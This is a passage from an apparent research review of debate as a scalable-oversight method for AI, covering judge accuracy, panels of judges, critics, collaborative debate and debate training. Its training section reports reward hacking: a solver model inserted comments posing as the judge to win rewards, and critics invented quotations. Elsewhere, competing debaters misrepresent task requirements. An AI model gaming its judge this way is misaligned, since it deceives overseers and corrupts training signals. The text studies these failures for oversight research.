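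How much the judge must read is a smaller problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits of a debate and its source material a judge has to inspect. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a wrong step. For a computation with a million logic gates, identifying the disputed gate takes 20 bits, and checking it takes 3 more. The researchers prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

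Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention around 20 queries for an input of a million bits in their conclusion, but this is close to the minimum for any problem that depends on the whole input. If checking the debate took a trillion gates, their formula would give 43 queries. That is still very few, but each query reads only one bit, which is much less than a sentence. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find any hidden flaw. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would need so few queries.

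### Arguments that are hard to cut into paths

Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose five independent studies each double the odds that a bridge would pay for itself. Together they raise even odds to 32 to 1. If the opponent shows that one study is worthless, the odds are still 16 to 1, so a judge who treats one refuted point as decisive will reject a well-supported claim. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater has overstated it. They also suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and let the other dispute any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

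Examining a single study also can't show whether the five are independent. If they all rely on the same traffic survey, the odds may be only 2 to 1, yet a debate that follows one path into a single study might turn up no flaw in it. The opponent has to dispute how the studies were combined. The prover-estimator protocol suits cumulative evidence better, because stability requires the conclusion to survive a few bad studies.

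A tree can represent a premise shared by several branches (fan-out) only by repeating it in each one. In the original game, this repetition does no harm if the premise is false and keeps the same meaning throughout, because the opponent only has to refute one copy. If the meaning changes from branch to branch, the opponent needs cross-examination to expose the change.

Shared premises cause more trouble when claims have probabilities. If three reports are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that at least two are right is 97.2% if they are independent, but 90% if they depend on the same forecast and are all right or all wrong. Barnes and Christiano handle such cases by having debaters assume that earlier answers are right when they give later ones. In the prover-estimator protocol, the estimator can assign probabilities to combinations of the sub-claims under one claim. But once the prover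 picks a sub-claim, only that sub-claim's own probability carries over to the next round, so its links to the other branches no longer affect the score. The debaters also have to notice that two branches share a premise, an ability the ranking experiment did not test.

Arguments that attack each other create a different problem, because a path between them can go on indefinitely. One debater can keep saying that the site floods, and the other that it has never flooded. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled and successfully defends that view, which would correspond to the label "undecided". They warn that debate would become useless if this defence worked on every question.

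Disputes with three or more positions only partly fit the game. Two debaters can handle many options if the judge can compare any two of them, since a debater who doesn't name the best option will lose to one who does. But suppose a judge prefers a bridge to a ferry because it is faster, a ferry to no crossing because people need to get across, and no crossing to a bridge because of the cost. Every option then loses to another, so whoever answers second can always win, and the result doesn't show which option is best.

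Irving and colleagues consider a version with more debaters, in which a new pair speaks at each step, so no debater has a reason to defend someone else's earlier mistake. The judge would have to score statements made in the middle of the debate, which is harder than deciding who won, just as a beginner can count the score in Go but can't tell which move lost the game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether a third debater would reduce how much a judge has to read. With only two debaters, a third position may never come up. If one defends the bridge and the other the ferry, neither gains by pointing out that the old road is good enough.

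## How well weak judges and panels decide debates

In oversight debate, the judge only has to read a short exchange between two debaters and decide who is right. In recent experiments, human judges were somewhat more accurate with the debate than without it. For language model judges, the effect ranged from a clear gain in accuracy to a clear loss.

The early successes came mostly from tests that hid the evidence from the judge. For example, the debaters had read a story, and the judge had to answer questions about it from their arguments and quotations. Debate can help in such a test just by showing the judge the relevant passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge sees the whole problem. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. The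 newer experiments mostly use this harder setting.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed the same kind of debate to people and eight language models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific topics that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for research into such flights and then gave up on them as unworkable.

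Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. They wrote each turn simultaneously, so neither could answer the other until the next turn. The judge chose a statement before and after the debate, which separates what the debate added from what the judge already knew. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for an assigned statement, which might be the false one, and the judge asked it questions.

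The researchers recruited people online and kept 507 responses. The table shows how often people chose the true statement. The people in the last two rows later discussed their answers, but these figures are from before the discussion.

| What people saw | Number of people | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
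| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

In the first row, the main result, 19 people corrected a wrong answer and 4 abandoned a right one. After a correction for multiple tests, the p-value (the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect) was .028. But this group happened to start well below 50%, and its final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

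The people in the last two rows had done the same thing up to that point, and the two groups gained 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The benefit therefore looks real, but closer to ten points than sixteen.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the main debate group. If people tended to believe the consultant, who argued for the false statement about half the time, their accuracy would be near 50%.

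Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. The evidence for this is weak, because the 58.4% in the second row could easily be due to chance, and people answered different questions before and after the debate.

### Why the models gained less

The models already knew many of the answers, so the researchers tested them as judges in two ways. In the first, the models judged with whatever they knew. In the second, the prompt gave each judge a general belief about the topic, which was true for half the judges and false for the rest. One false belief was that supersonic aircraft have never existed. An asterisk marks changes with a p-value below .05.

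| Judge | Own knowledge, before → after | With a prompted belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40%* | 51.51% → 52.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 52.27% → 50.75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 52.52% → 53.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 50.25% → 60.10%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 53.79% → 60.86%* |

When models used their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points (p = .068), and it lost about eight from consultancy. Three small open models also got worse. Gemma 3 4B had the largest reported drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about the level of guessing.

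The paper's title implies a stronger contrast than these results support. The five large models had much less room to improve than people did, and they were still right far more often after the debate. When prompted beliefs put the models near 50% at the start, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained as much as people did and GPT-4o gained seven points.

Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched in its prompted belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. However, the prompt instructed judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

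Each debate had two speakers, at most 600 words and one question with two possible answers, so the judge had very little to keep track of. Branching and a large number of speakers therefore can't explain the losses, and a judge can evidently fail to decide a dispute well even when its structure is simple.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They also point out that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found losses in 2024 when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small models too far below them. This explanation is tentative because the judges also differed in many other ways.

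### Panels of judges

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a jury with varied members could make it harder for a dishonest debater to exploit a judge's mistakes.

For example, in the earlier tree of 243 end points, a single judge with a 1% error rate at each end point had a 91% chance of making at least one error. If three judges decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, the error rate at each end point falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of an error anywhere in the tree falls to about 7%. If all three make the same errors, the chance stays at 91%.

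To see how voting affects human accuracy, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They then combined the answers each group's members had already given, so the members never met or voted.

- A majority vote was right for 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it.
- A vote weighted by each person's confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

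Both gains were significant (p = .028) and larger than the gains of individuals. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because voting amplifies individuals' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent people are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right about 43% of the time, but if each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. The advantage of weighted over plain voting after the debate comes from only two of the 72 groups.

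Group discussion did not make people more accurate. Individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. When one person discussed the question with two models that argued for opposite sides, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

The model panels had three or seven judges prompted to hold certain beliefs. No method significantly improved the group decisions. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of majority voting rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and that of weighted voting rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. When the judges had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion.

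The design keeps these figures near 50%. In half the panels, judges with a true belief outnumbered those with a false belief by one, and in the other half they were outnumbered by one. If every judge stuck to its belief, a majority vote would be right exactly half the time. These results therefore show only that voting couldn't overcome beliefs that the prompt had given to most of a panel, and they don't establish that panels of models are unhelpful in general.

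Discussion did help mixed panels, in which five different models supplied the seven judges. The debate first lowered the accuracy of individual answers from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion then raised it to 64.3% (p = .006). These judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

### Right minorities that gave way

Judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer during discussion, much as agents do in group debates. The table shows how often minority judges changed their answer when the panel did not have to agree.

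| Panel | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges with the wrong answer did. In the three-judge panels, this happened even though the judges with the right answer were slightly more confident on average. Carro and colleagues conclude that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would challenge the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

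The evidence for this is weak. In the analysis that controls for how confident the minority and majority were, the difference could be due to chance (p = .22). The researchers also mention that judges with false beliefs may have stuck more closely to their prompts, in which case the arguments would not explain the difference.

The pattern reversed in mixed panels, clearly with seven judges. This may be because copies of a model tend to find the same bad argument convincing, while a different model is more likely to notice the flaw. Agreement among similar judges is weak evidence that they are right, as it was with the models that judged arguments pair by pair.

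### When a critic helps

The debaters in these experiments had to defend whichever statement they received. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave debaters more freedom in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right.

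In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy because the proposer doesn't have to argue for an answer it might otherwise reject.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could see each problem in full. The researchers averaged two F1 scores, one for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The table shows how much this average changed when a critic took part.

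| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in score, in points | Judge checks the solution itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
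| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are significant and the last two changes are not. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. The last column shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge worked through the solution itself.

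Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right solutions about as often as before. This matters if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because approving a wrong solution reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge. These judges also checked less when a critic was present, and treated its remarks as testimony to summarise.

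This explanation is plausible but rests on only five pairs. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, as the researchers acknowledge.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's score, so a program that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well as the judge. That is reassuring if the critic's goal is to be right, but an oversight judge also has to handle a critic whose only goal is to win.

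In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the solution and the critic's first remarks gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate, so further replies made almost no difference. The judges gained from checking one objection, and the test provides little evidence of whether they could follow a longer chain of replies.

### Collaboration instead of competition

Two groups of researchers have tried removing the competition between debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which two models with different answers look for the premise or step they disagree on. Either model may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

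The researchers used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models initially answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, and the table shows their average accuracy in every row except the last.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
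| Two independent explanations | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always choosing Claude or Kimi's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

One of the two answers in each debate was always right, so guessing at random would score 50%, and judges did no better after a debate. Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points but did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger model of each pair. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, collaboration also did worse than showing the judge two independent explanations.

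In the collaborative version, the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models reach the right answer through discussion, rather than how well the judge decides.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest. They say a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate, but they did not test this. Collaboration looks riskier when one model is dishonest, because if it persuades its partner it will almost certainly persuade the judge too, while in a debate the honest model would at least keep objecting.

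*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared competition and collaboration between debaters on finding mistakes in text written by GPT-4. The judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so the study did not test weak judges. The main measure of success was F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall (the share of mistakes found).

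With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters, the average F2 score over ten runs was 83.5 out of 100 when they collaborated and 62.1 when they competed. Debaters who only sought agreement scored 82.1, and GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. Competition scored badly because it led the judge to miss many mistakes. In the transcripts, competing debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims.

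However, a judge can get a high F2 by reporting mistakes everywhere. If half the texts contained a mistake, a judge that reported one in every text would score 83. On the maths task, a single run of the collaborative method had an F1 of 78.4 and an F2 of 90.1. These scores imply that it found every mistake, but that over a third of the mistakes it reported were not there.

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that competition can't guarantee that a debate will help. If a judge ignores the debaters, they have no reason to say anything informative, and if they say nothing informative, the judge is right to ignore them. But Chen and colleagues compare the worst stable outcome of competition with the best one of collaboration. They also define collaborating debaters as ones whose goal is to inform the judge, which assumes much of what they set out to show.

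### Training against a weak judge

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, which puts more pressure on a judge because the debaters have thousands of chances to discover its weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training on competition-style maths problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts serve as the rewards.

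A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique for the judge and received the remaining share as its reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

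Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because on tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

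This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

The critic often pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also raised minor objections to the wording of problems. Late in training, it rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when the prompt told it to, because it earned rewards only when the judge rejected the solution.

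To test whether a longer debate would help a weaker judge, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge tended to accept them. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. A reply did not help with the normal judge.

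This is some evidence that a weak judge can accept a solution again after someone answers an objection to it, which is the simplest form of reinstatement. However, the solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic, so its replies were not purely logical.

In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately. So the critic could learn to recognise errors, but convincing the judge was harder.

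*Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment. Kenton and colleagues say that the solver's accuracy rose there too, but that the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They think the problems were too easy, so the model had little left to learn about solving or criticising them. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it is hard to be sure why the results differ.

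### Debates with only two sides

All these oversight experiments had two debaters, and the judge usually had to decide a single question. None shows how a judge copes when a third debater defends another position, or when one argument bears on several disputed claims. The largest discussions were among the judges, in panels of up to seven, after the debate had ended.
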